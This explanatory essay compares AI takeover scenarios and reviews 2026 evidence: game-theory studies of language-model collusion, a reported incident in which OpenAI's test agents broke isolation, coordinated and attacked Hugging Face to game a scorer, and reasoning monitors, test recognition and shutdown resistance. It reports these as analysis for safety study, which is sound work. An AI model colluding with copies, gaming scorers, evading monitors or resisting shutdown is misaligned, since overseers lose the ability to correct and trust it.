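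The example leaves out most of what the scenarios are about. It fixes each AI's probability in advance, but an AI that sees others joining may become more willing to join, as in Christiano's comparison with a revolt or coup. It assumes the loyal AIs do nothing, when they might fight back or warn people. It gives the ten AIs equal power and only one chance to act. It also ignores that AIs with different aims would have to divide what they had won. The 0.3 is invented, and nobody knows how strongly the decisions of real AIs would be correlated.

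### What happens when researchers put AIs together

Experiments give some idea of that correlation, at least in small games. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The researchers told each model how similar its partner was, from 0% to 100%, and collected ten answers at each level.

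When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, betrayed its partner essentially every time. Six of the nine always betrayed at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini betrayed its partner at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, where it did so in 70% of its answers, and never cooperated above that. GPT-4o mixed the two choices at every level.

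Two AIs that check each other's work for a company are in a similar position. If they cooperate in this sense, they may be colluding against the company. The models' written reasoning also resembles Drexler's worst case. At high similarity, up to 96% of the answers contained some version of the argument that a partner who thinks the same way will make the same choice. The models gave their own gain as an important reason and rarely mentioned the common good.

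It is less clear whether the models can tell when they are alike. Kundu and colleagues found that Gemini and Claude responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. Models that read another model's reasoning consistently rated it as very similar to their own. An AI that overestimates similarity in this way might expect help that never comes, which would make a premature attempt at defection more likely.

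Cooperation became much harder in a game with more than two players. Kundu and colleagues also have a mathematical model of why group size could matter. Suppose each agent believes that if it changes its strategy, every other agent will make the same change with probability b. A shared strategy is stable if no agent would want to leave it on that belief. With n agents, and a gap of R between the best and worst possible payoffs, a stable strategy can fall short of the best shared one by at most

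R × (1 − b^(n−1))

If b is 0.9, the largest possible shortfall is 10% of R for two agents and 61% for ten. The guarantee weakens as the group grows, but a weaker guarantee doesn't prove that large groups must fail. The result is consistent with Drexler's view that a few similar systems are the most likely to act as one.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play one another in about 53,000 one-shot games, using 13 models. They told each player only that the others were running the same model, and the players couldn't communicate. A score of 0 meant the result of the worst equilibrium in which all players randomise in the same way, and 1 meant the best joint result. In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of seven types of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four. Smaller open-weight models scored much lower.

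Many of the smaller models failed when the two players had to make different choices to get the best result. Several scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible outcome, because identical players tended to make the same choices. In games between teams, with four to six agents in total, most of the smaller models often did worse than the equilibrium, and their scores fell further when each agent had three options instead of two. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two strongest models out of the team games because of the cost, so they did not test whether large groups of frontier AIs would also fail.

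Copies of an AI might find it easier to all stop work on the same day than to divide up a complicated plan without talking. Many plots need a division of labour, which would probably require the AIs to communicate. *Colosseum* (2026) gave two agents in a cooperative group a secret channel without asking them to collude, and found that this alone changed both their messages and the advantage they gained as a pair. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offered twelve models a secret channel or a strategic hint, described as unfair to the other players. Because the models were handed the opportunity, the study could test their willingness to collude separately from their ability to find a way to do it.

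Thinking alike doesn't guarantee good results for a group either. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) found that stronger models can make everyone worse off when resources are limited. All these games are also very different from a takeover. They are played for points, most last a single round, and cooperating with a partner in a game doesn't show that a model would deceive its owner.

### The Hugging Face incident

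In July 2026, some of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to attack software found a way to leave messages for one another, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research counted roughly 1,200 participating agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

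Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way, and wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them. They weren't trying to take over anything. METR judged that they attacked mainly to understand how the scorer worked, more than to steal answers. The investigators used AI to classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. An agent could have more than one motive, and the investigators didn't have time to check the labels in detail. The attack was pointless because the agents already had a way to produce correct answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them.

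Four of Drexler's five conditions favoured collusion. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents were copies of one unreleased research model. The agents could see one another's messages and respond over several days. The messages told everyone what the others knew, and the group could carry on if some refused. Only the number of agents should have made collusion harder, and it didn't. So the incident fits Drexler's account of when collusion happens, but weakens his claim that people can readily avoid it, because OpenAI intended to keep the agents apart, which is one of his main remedies, and the separation failed.

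The agents influenced one another's decisions. The share of agents on the message board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent showed the others a way in that worked. Christiano predicted this kind of jump in a 2023 talk, though the AIs he described join because of what they expect to gain. By contrast, some of these agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances on the test, and the investigators noticed none that left the work to others.

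Within four days the agents also developed rules for working together. Some assigned tasks to others, and one sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. They used signals to ask others to wait or to veto a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Ngo had asked whether AIs would have ways to coordinate and make commitments, and these agents built simple ones without being told to. The rules didn't always work, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that ignored requests to pause and got in the way of one another's work.

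OpenAI found that some agents refused to join and some took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea on ethical grounds. But no agent alerted a human. The investigators found only three to six that considered it, and some agents with concerns posted them on the message board instead. This is a weakness in any plan that relies on one honest AI to expose the rest, because an AI can refuse to take part and still not tell a human.

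These agents had little to lose, so the incident doesn't test Ngo's argument about powerful systems that want to protect what they have. They were also all trying to beat the same scorer and had no prize to divide, so they had little reason to fear betrayal, unlike Agent-4 and Deep-1.

OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication came from training that let agents work together, and says the agents didn't consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on. In one case an agent stopped because it recognised that its instructions didn't cover attacking an outside company. Another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. If OpenAI is right about the main cause, training could reduce the danger, and the company says it is now teaching its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. An AI that has learned to ask who authorised a request might also be a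 better check on other AIs.

The agents in the attack may not be typical. Before the incident, OpenAI models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks these agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never joined the discussion. Many probably never found it, so their absence doesn't show that they would have refused to take part.

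Some evidence suggests that AIs outside the group would have been a useful check. OpenAI has a system that monitors agents' reasoning, but it wasn't running during this test. When OpenAI later ran the monitor on the records, it found that the monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This result comes from OpenAI itself, which had by then improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident.

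The outside investigators had to rely on AI too, because they had six days on OpenAI's premises to review about 1,300 very long records. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. They never caught it plainly lying, but it played down or misread what the agents had done in some of the summaries it wrote, and they say it would have been hard to tell if it had misled them on purpose.

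## Whether a decisive moment returns when people try to take back control

In the slow stories, no AI openly tries to win and nobody seriously tries to stop the AIs, so nobody finds out whether they could win. These stories may seem to contain no decisive moment only because nothing happens that would reveal one. We can look for one by supposing that, on some date in each story, people seriously tried to take power back from AI systems by switching them off, replacing them, or reclaiming the decisions, money and weapons they control. Who or what would stop those people, and from what date would such an attempt fail?

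An AI that refuses its operators' order to shut down is defecting. If it would refuse and win, the decisive defection moment has already come, however well the AI has behaved until then. But an attempt to take back control can also fail while every AI obeys. A city may run out of food because nobody knows how to run the warehouses without software, or a rival may invade a country that has switched off its defences. So the test has to record why people fail as well as when they fail.

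The attempt also changes the AI's incentives. In the simple model from the first section, an AI that values success at 100, failure at 0 and complying at 60 waits until its chance of success passes 60%. If engineers try to switch it off for good, complying may be worth only 5, so the AI resists once its chance of success passes 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show why an AI that would have left people alone for years might fight on the day they try to remove it. An AI that cares only about finishing a limited job has no reason to resist being switched off once the job is done.

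The answer also depends on who makes the attempt:

| Story | One company or country tries alone | The leading governments try together |
|---|---|---|
| Part I of *What failure looks like* | It falls behind economically and militarily | Millions of AI systems pursuing simple goals work against them |
| The slow Production Web | Rivals take its business or influence | They face a civil war |
| Gradual disempowerment | It gives up growth while other countries get stronger | They can still change course now, but nobody knows for how long |
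| Drexler's services | It loses some services, but its leaders can change their plans | They succeed, if they have kept strategic decisions and strong defences |

### Shulman and Christiano on how the slow story ends

Christiano's Part I doesn't identify a last day on which people could have taken back control, but his exchange with Carl Shulman in the comments suggests there was one.

The news site Vox described Part I as a story about human irrelevance, and Part II as a collapse after which persuasive machines keep advising people. Shulman thought Christiano's wording systematically led readers to misread the scenarios this way. As he understood them, AIs end up controlling or creating military force that people couldn't overcome even if they united, and then take what people own.

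Christiano agreed that Vox had misread him, and that his phrase "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. But he didn't want to emphasise robot armies. He expected failure soon after it becomes possible, before robots could defeat a united humanity, since AIs would have easier options than winning a clean war. He also worried that talk of such a war would make unity and stability look like a solution, when he thought they were only a stopgap. Shulman accepted that AIs could act earlier against a divided humanity, and by other means, but thought they would still end up controlling the means of force. He wanted readers to know about that outcome as well as the path to it.

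In Part I, Christiano didn't expect robot armies at first. He thought developers could probably build AIs that really avoid killing people, for example by training them to take actions whose predicted results look acceptable on video. The videos would still look fine as the world went wrong, because the real problem would involve facts too complicated for people to understand. Shulman pointed out that AIs might tamper with the cameras, as Christiano had written elsewhere. Christiano replied that most plausible routes to tampering would give hints that a weaker AI could recognise, so he expected this protection to fail quite late.

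He agreed that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps within about a year. But he argued that by the time robot armies are killing everyone, people will have lost their chance long ago. He placed the important decisions in Part I, before everything got out of control. The two men therefore disagree mainly about which part of the story to emphasise.

Christiano came close to stating the reversal test in a 2021 podcast interview, when the host, Daniel Filan, asked why people would find it hard to take back work they had delegated to AI. Christiano answered that people may have nothing else that works nearly as well, so giving up AI would be a hard coordination problem, and that they may be unsure whether things are going well until it is too late. He imagined a world with 10 billion people and 100 billion human-level AIs. If the AIs turned out to be working against people, they might already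 have seized the machinery that people would need to delegate the work to anyone else, and he said a system that had done this "could clearly stop you".

By default, he expected AIs to be running most of the militaries that mattered. Trouble would start when people tried to turn the AIs off. The AIs might refuse, or there might be violent conflict or manipulation. He thought it more likely that people wouldn't try very hard to turn them off. He compared them to someone who is very rich on paper and gives her subordinates orders, but nothing ever happens and she can't find out whom to hold accountable.

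The same AIs could therefore produce a war or a slow drift, depending on how hard people push back. The drift also contains a decisive defection moment, but nobody notices it because nobody tests whether people could still take back control. This is probably the right reading of Part I, though it assumes that the AIs would resist. If they all stayed as easy to correct as YouTube's recommendation software, people might take back control quite late in the scenario.

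Christiano's best guess was that one to five years would pass between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete. An attempt to take back control could go from practical to hopeless within that time. Shulman also expected little time in between. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the earlier damage, while people who had lost the power to reverse things would go on to lose nearly all control.

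Another commenter imagined a takeover that works mostly through persuasion, with AIs eliminating people only as an afterthought. Everyone might even agree to "euthanasia" without understanding what it meant. People might then never try to take back control, because the AIs would have persuaded them not to want it.

### The Production Web: a shutdown means civil war

In one version of the slow story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, people come close to trying to take back control. Citizens ask for a shutdown, but governments refuse to start a civil war over it. They would be fighting both the companies and "the people depending on them to survive", so part of the opposition is human.

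In Critch's scenario, governments never go to war to shut the companies down, though they might have won. At this point he describes a shutdown as terribly expensive, and it may be some time before it becomes impossible. He says only later that people can't stop the companies, and he gives no date for either stage. In the fast version, the automated organisations arrange to build well-defended facilities before people can organise any opposition, and construction starts within six months. Stopping them might already be very difficult while most people are still pleased with the free goods.

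Governments also couldn't solve the problem by closing the worst offender, since another company would take its place. They would need to act against many companies at once and probably in many countries.

In the discussion of Critch's stories, one participant suggested that military leaders might be able to take decisions back from AI but not want to. Once a war has started, they may believe that their AIs fight better than they could, and that stepping in would give the enemy a decisive advantage.

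The slow Production Web therefore probably contains a decisive moment that nobody notices, though it is less clearly a moment of defection. AIs are defecting if machines defend the factories against a lawful shutdown, but they may not have disobeyed anyone if the defenders are frightened customers.

### Gradual disempowerment: the chance of success falls by degrees

People's bargaining power comes from their role as soldiers as well as from their votes, strikes and taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments have had to treat soldiers and their families reasonably well, because an angry army can overthrow a government or stand aside while others do. AI could weaken these sources of power at different times, so people might lose the power to strike years before they lost the protection of a human army.

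People may start to lose the ability to reverse course before AI takes over their work. If a company expects to automate a task in five years, it has less reason to train people for it, and students have less reason to learn it. This speeds up automation and leaves fewer people able to take the work back. Later, an economy built around AI might stop maintaining the supply chains that keep people alive, which switching off the AIs wouldn't restore.

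Owning property may not be enough to preserve people's power either. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. This shows that owners can fall behind during rapid growth, but it is weaker evidence that all people could lose out to AI, because the aristocrats lost out to other people.

Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still intervene. They name no date after which it will be too late, and there may be no precise one. Suppose the chance that an attempt would succeed falls steadily from 95% to 5% over 18 years. It drops below 80% after three years and below 20% after 15, so two careful observers using those cut-offs could date the loss of control 12 years apart. If the same fall took 18 months, their dates would be only a year apart. Christiano and Shulman expect a fall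 more like the fast one.

A slow decline also makes it hard to organise a response around a deadline. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* concludes that much of the work would have to come after AI has spread, by managing how society uses it and making sure people's needs are met. However, Kulveit and colleagues quote Bostrom's 2002 remark that even if such a decline takes a long time, near-term choices may determine whether it becomes inevitable. The most important moment could then come while it is still easy to change course.

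Jedlička would expect people to run the test early. He lists ways social conflict could make events branch or reverse, including political movements and differences in how fast countries adopt AI. A country that adopts it slowly would keep skills and institutions that others had lost. But he also lists people's attachment to AI, which could lead some to oppose a withdrawal. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. This supports his view that nothing forces people to give up control. It is weaker evidence that they could take it back, because he doesn't estimate how often their resistance would succeed.

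### Drexler's services: keeping control, or only delaying its loss

In Drexler's world, people can change course because their leaders never gave up the important decisions. He distinguishes taking part in AI research from guiding and monitoring it, so researchers can leave the fast daily work to machines while people outside it choose its direction and watch the results. Drexler also favours building systems from separate parts, which are easier to test and upgrade. A hospital could then replace its scheduling service without losing its diagnostic one. This would be harder in 2026, because many services run on the same few general models, and withdrawing one model would stop many services at once.

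If Drexler's conditions hold, there is no decisive defection moment, because an AI that resisted would lose. But many protective measures, such as manual controls, spare parts and trained staff, only delay that moment, because stronger AIs may eventually overcome them. Christiano made a similar objection to relying on human unity.

A simple calculation shows the difference. Let m be people's capacity to take back control divided by the AIs' capacity to resist. If the AIs' capacity is multiplied by a every year and people's by b, and a is larger than b, an attempt starts to fail after

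ln(m) / ln(a/b) years

Suppose that people begin with ten times the AIs' capacity, which grows by 50% a year while theirs grows by 30%.

| What people change | When an attempt starts to fail |
|---|---|
| Nothing | After 16 years |
| They double their capacity once | After 21 years |
| They raise their growth to 45% a year | After 68 years |
| They raise their growth to 50% a year | Never |

A single large effort delays the decisive moment by about five years. To remove it, people have to keep up with the AIs' growth indefinitely. The numbers are invented, and using a single number for each side's capacity leaves out the possibility that the AIs need only one gap in the defences. People could probably match such fast growth only with help from other AIs, which they would have to be able to trust. Drexler himself says that the AI services he describes would reduce the problem of controlling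 general agents but not solve it.

### Is it a defection if nobody tries to take control back?

Suppose people could have switched the AIs off on Monday but not on Tuesday, and didn't want to on either day. A natural objection is that no AI disobeyed anyone, so it seems odd to say a defection moment came on Tuesday.

The definition already allows for this, because it depends on what would happen if an AI tried. If the AIs would have refused a shutdown on a given day and won, people had lost control by that day, even though nobody noticed. The objection is stronger when the AIs would have obeyed. If people would starve or lose to a rival without the AIs, and so keep them on, people are stuck, but that alone does not give any AI the power to defect successfully.

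Resistance from AIs and dependence on them call for different preparations. Training AIs to accept a shutdown helps with AIs that would resist, but it doesn't help a city that can't feed itself without them. Food reserves, trained staff and agreements between rival countries help with dependence. They also make resistance less likely to succeed, so they are useful even if nobody knows which problem is larger.

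The objection also assumes that people's choices are their own. In the interview, Christiano worried that AI could change what people want as well as what they can do. A society that had taken a bad path would be happy with where it was, and nobody outside it could point out the mistake. If AIs had shaped people's wishes, their not wanting power back would be poor evidence that they had given it up freely.

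A temporary shutdown can show whether people can cope without AI. It is much weaker evidence of whether the AIs would resist a permanent one, because an AI that expects to be restarted soon has little to lose by complying. Telling the AIs that the shutdown was permanent would make the test more realistic, but it would also give them a reason to resist.

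## What warnings each scenario predicts, and what had been seen by late 2026

A permanent shutdown is a drastic way to find out whether people still have control. A less drastic way is to watch for the failures and odd test results that occur anyway, and the scenarios predict different ones.

| Scenario | Warning it predicts | Who sees it | Before the decisive moment? | What would count against the scenario |
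|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Suspicious test results, then a leaked memo | Safety staff, then everyone | Yes, by a few months | Capable AIs that reason in readable English and show no plotting |
| The 2026 variant | Hospital deaths, then a failed alignment test | The public and the government | Yes, but the hostile AI has already escaped | A fatal AI accident that changes nothing in politics |
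| Sable | Nothing that settles the matter | Nobody in time | No | Alignment that still holds once an AI could win |
| Christiano's Part I | Scandals over measures that AIs have gamed | Customers, inspectors and reformers | Yes, but people disagree about what they mean | People keep correcting the measures cheaply as AI does more |
| Christiano's Part II | Small failures, perhaps no medium-sized ones | The people who run the systems | Yes, but they don't show how large the danger is | Many medium-sized failures that lead people to rely less on AI |
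| The slow Production Web | Companies that their own boards can't follow | Directors and regulators | Probably | Owners who slow their companies down and don't lose out |
| Gradual disempowerment | Wages, votes and strikes that count for less | Anyone who measures them | Yes, if there is such a moment | People keep their influence after AI takes over most work |
| Drexler's services | Small failures before large ones | Developers and security planners | Yes, and good preparation means it never comes | A huge failure with no smaller ones before it |

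Almost every row includes a warning. In most of these scenarios, the problem is that people can't tell how large a danger the warning points to, or don't act on it.

### Do small failures come before large ones?

Drexler argues in his 2019 report that large successes and large failures rarely come before smaller ones. Developers test an AI service, put it to use, watch how it does and upgrade it, so they have several chances to learn. They can also pool what they learn. In one of his examples, a self-driving car company uses the experience of its whole fleet to improve every car. On this view, by the time a service runs a national power grid, its developers should have seen similar services fail in many less important places.

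Christiano accepts part of this. In Part II of *What failure looks like*, AI systems sometimes fail, but the failures don't show people how large the danger is. If people are good at catching failures while they are small, he writes, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all".

Both men expect small failures first. They disagree about whether anything will come between those and a large failure, and about how much people can learn from a small failure about a large one.

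An invented example shows how both could be right. Suppose AI systems in one country have 1,000 small failures a year. Operators stop nearly all of them early, and the rest grow into medium-sized failures, such as a city losing its water supply for a week. The country relies on AI more every year, so the chance that a medium-sized failure spreads beyond repair starts at zero and rises by five percentage points a year.

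| Small failures that operators stop early | Medium-sized failures a year | Average wait for the first | Chance that a failure at that date spreads beyond repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | About 5 weeks | 0.5% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 1 year | 5% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 10 years | 50% |

In the first row, people soon get a run of medium-sized warnings and will probably survive the early ones. In the last row, they get about ten quiet years and then have about an even chance of surviving the first serious failure. The danger comes from the country's growing dependence, which is easy to ignore while nothing goes wrong, rather than from the operators' care. If the country had kept its manual controls and held the chance of not surviving a serious failure at 5%, the ten quiet years would simply have been a benefit.

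Drexler's argument therefore works best for accidents, in a society that doesn't become more fragile in the meantime. A program that misreads a chart in a small clinic will probably misread it in a large hospital too, and one fix corrects the error everywhere.

An AI's small failures are a poor guide to what it would do with more at stake if it can tell which failures it would get away with. It can then misbehave only where being caught would do it little harm. In *AI 2027*, the safety team sets traps for Agent-3, such as telling it that the employee who monitors it has gone on sick leave. Agent-3 is clever enough to guess that such traps exist, perhaps partly because every mention of them has been removed from its training data. Agent-4 recognises its tests because they are shorter and simpler than its daily work.

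Drexler's argument also requires that a developer who learns from a failure has time to use the lesson before the next, much stronger system arrives. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano now sees a reasonable chance that within a year companies will build AI much better than people at almost everything, and that he doubts current risk assessment and governance are mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong. In 2019 Christiano feared that the warnings might not come, and he now also fears that people might miss them.

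Christiano's 2019 argument depends on people being good at stopping small failures, and in 2026 they weren't especially good at it. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an outside company. The attack did real harm and people recovered from it, so it is fair to call it a warning shot. The record so far looks more like the first row of the table than the last. But the situation in the first row can turn into the one in the last if companies become very good at catching misbehaviour and keep giving AI more to run.

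Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks it plausible that poor judgement and misalignment will be what holds back AI coders. If so, companies have a commercial reason to make their AIs more trustworthy, or at least make them seem so, because they can't get the full value of them otherwise.

### How AI 2027's predictions have held up

Anyone can check *AI 2027* against events because it gives many dates and numbers. In February 2026, two of its co-authors did so in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). For each measure, they estimated the actual pace of progress as a share of the scenario's pace. The overall figure was about 65%, and they judged most of the scenario's descriptions of the AI industry to be on schedule.

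That figure depends on how they averaged. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they preferred to average by category because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. After more data came in, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note saying the pace was more like 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70–90%.

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
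|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year in 2025 | OpenAI's reached about $20 billion |
| An AI company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI was, by October |
| Other companies are 3–9 months behind the leader | The top American companies are within about two months of each other |
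| China brings its AI research together under the state in mid-2026 | Forecasters had seen no sign of this by August |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | They were about seven months behind |
| The leader is secure against criminal hackers and its own insiders | Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against their own agents |

The AI Futures Project says its largest error was in forecasting public attention to AI. The survey it chose as a measure shows no increase, though the forecasters suspect it was a poor choice, because AI seems much more prominent than it was a year earlier. The error matters because the main warning in the project's scenario depends on public attention. When somebody leaks the memo about Agent-4, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and Congress starts issuing subpoenas.

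The closeness of the race matters more for the decisive moment. A gap of two months or less resembles the 2026 variant, in which OpenBrain's rivals are a month behind, more than the original. One reader of the grading doubted that any company is ahead, since different companies lead in different areas. But a two-month gap could become decisive if AI sped up research as much as it does in the story.

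The forecasters graded these predictions themselves. One reader had guessed 75–80% without calculating, which is close to their figure, while another complained that some predictions were too vague to grade. More importantly, almost all the predictions that have come due are about speed, money and computing power, and revenue would grow just as fast if every AI were loyal. The story's claims about hidden aims concern Agent-4, which doesn't exist until September 2027, so good grades for 2025 and 2026 are little evidence for or against those claims.

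One prediction that does concern misbehaviour may have failed. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected that AI products in 2025 would no longer do anything as extreme as what Bing's Sydney did in 2023. Lifland and Kokotajlo mention the MechaHitler episode, in which xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, as a possible counterexample. They weren't sure it counted, because users had provoked some of it.

### The forecast that changed in November

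The group has several times revised its forecasts of when the story's later events could happen. In 2025 it pushed the dates back. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

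The largest change came in November. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, looking at internal data and interviewing staff. METR combined Anthropic's results on many tests into one score and estimated that since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the tests' difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that about 80% of the current speedup comes from AI helping with the research, but stressed that this guess is very uncertain.

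Four-fifths of the extra 90% is about 70%, so AI alone would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this is five months ahead of the scenario, though they had expected much less. In both earlier gradings, AI's help with research was one of the measures furthest behind schedule.

All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. Roughly, this means a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance for 2027 at somewhat under 50% and says some forecasters are overreacting to a single report.

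The technology writer Ramez Naam disagrees with the forecasters more sharply. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares such forecasts with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Between June and October, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's AI could finish 80% of the time grew far more slowly than in *AI 2027*, and the gap is widening. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark.

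His criticism applies to METR's score, since most of its tests have clear goals and checkable results. But it doesn't refute the finding, because he has little data from Anthropic. AI may be getting better at tidy research tasks twice as fast while improving slowly at messy work. In that case, the dates in the forecast depend on how much of AI research is tidy.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether progress has sped up. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one can still argue from public models alone that it hasn't, apart from a single jump. The speedup is clear only when METR includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version of the report. This fits the part of *AI 2027* in which a small group inside an AI company and the government knows how fast AI is advancing and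 everyone else underestimates it.

Faster progress would leave less time between a warning and the decisive moment. In the story, about four months pass between the first suspicious results on Agent-4 and the point when Agent-5 is secure.

Lifland wrote that he was very worried people might no longer control their future within 3 to 12 months. Forecasters disagreed in the replies about what this means. One reader asked whether Lifland meant something concrete, such as "if humans try to shut down AI, they will prevent it", and wondered whether people might already have lost control three months earlier. An OpenAI employee said that some people use the phrase to mean extinction and others something more like gradual disempowerment. thezvi thinks the loss will probably be gradual, but that it is still useful to talk about a point of no return.

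### How companies and governments responded

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident in new safeguards, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026).

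A few days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authority. Employees also called for a slower pace in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier".

The government's response was milder. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that no court can enforce (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board.

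In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders are interested when the safety team asks them to freeze Agent-4, but they keep using it because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is close behind. OpenAI held back a model because of its own test results, which is better than the story predicts. Government responses have been milder than in either story. In the 2026 variant, after four deaths, Congress forces companies to hand over their best models for testing.

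By late November OpenAI had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 (thezvi, *AI #196*). The company may have fixed the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, or the new models may be better at passing the test. Agent-3's developers face the same question when the model stops making up data. A clean score can't show which is true, so someone would have to look for the same fault in situations that the company hadn't trained on.

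OpenAI also published how well its models predict text during the first stage of training, asked other companies to do the same, and proposed using this measure to pace progress. A shared measure would help companies that are willing to slow down but don't trust each other, though it would be of little use for judging whether a model is loyal. thezvi also reported plans for joint guardrails and a call by senators for action on AI.

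Less reliable evidence suggests that the race continued. *2027*, from the personal blog therandomarchivist, reports that OpenAI rated Astra 6.2 as High for AI self-improvement in a 17 November document. It also quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was starting to get onto the "treadmill" of AI that improves itself.

Christiano now wants companies to pause developing better methods until their security and alignment are ready, but he isn't sure they could do this safely. If a company built a very powerful AI and then delayed using it, he thinks there is a good chance that somebody would steal it or the methods behind it. Something similar happens in the 2026 variant, where America orders a shutdown after a copy of the AI has reached China.

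### Which facts fit which story

| What people saw in 2026 | Scenarios it fits | Scenarios it fits less well |
|---|---|---|
| Many copies of one model attacked an outside company | Christiano's Part II, and any story in which copies act together | Stories in which the AI behaves perfectly until it strikes |
| OpenAI paused training and held back a model | Drexler's services, and the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* | The Production Web, where companies that slow down lose |
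| OpenAI released newer models within two months | Nearly all of them | None |
| The White House accord had no legal force | The Production Web and gradual disempowerment | The 2026 variant, where Congress acts |
| The top American companies were close together | The 2026 variant | The original *AI 2027* |
| Progress sped up most in unreleased models | *AI 2027* and Cotra's story | Drexler's services, where outsiders have time to prepare |

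No scenario matches the evidence in every row, and several matches are loose. For example, OpenAI's pauses lasted weeks, so they don't show what a company would do if slowing down set it back a year. The pauses are also consistent with Critch's argument, which is about the effects of competition over many years.

The release of newer models is the weakest evidence for distinguishing between the scenarios. Drexler would expect developers to find a fault, repair it and carry on. Christiano and Cotra would expect the same steps, followed by a model that hides the fault better. The difference may become visible only much later.

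The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against the simple idea that AIs will give no sign of trouble until they can win. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the agents in the attack were much weaker than the AI they fear, and the attack doesn't show whether that AI would give any warning.

### Why a failed defection says little about a successful one

The agents in that attack were trying to pass a test. Success would not have given them lasting power, and they lost very little by failing. In the model from the first section, an AI in that position will make an attempt even at very poor odds, while one that expects a much better chance later will behave well in the meantime. Anyone who studies only failed attempts is therefore studying AIs that had little to gain by waiting or that misjudged their chances.

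Cheating on a test can be weak evidence that a model is dangerous. In an invented example, 10% of models would seize power if they safely could. On a hard test, 30% of those models cheat, and so do 20% of the harmless ones. Catching a model cheating then raises the probability that it is dangerous from 10% to about 14%, and if it doesn't cheat, the probability falls only to about 9%. Cheating is worth fixing whether or not the model is dangerous.

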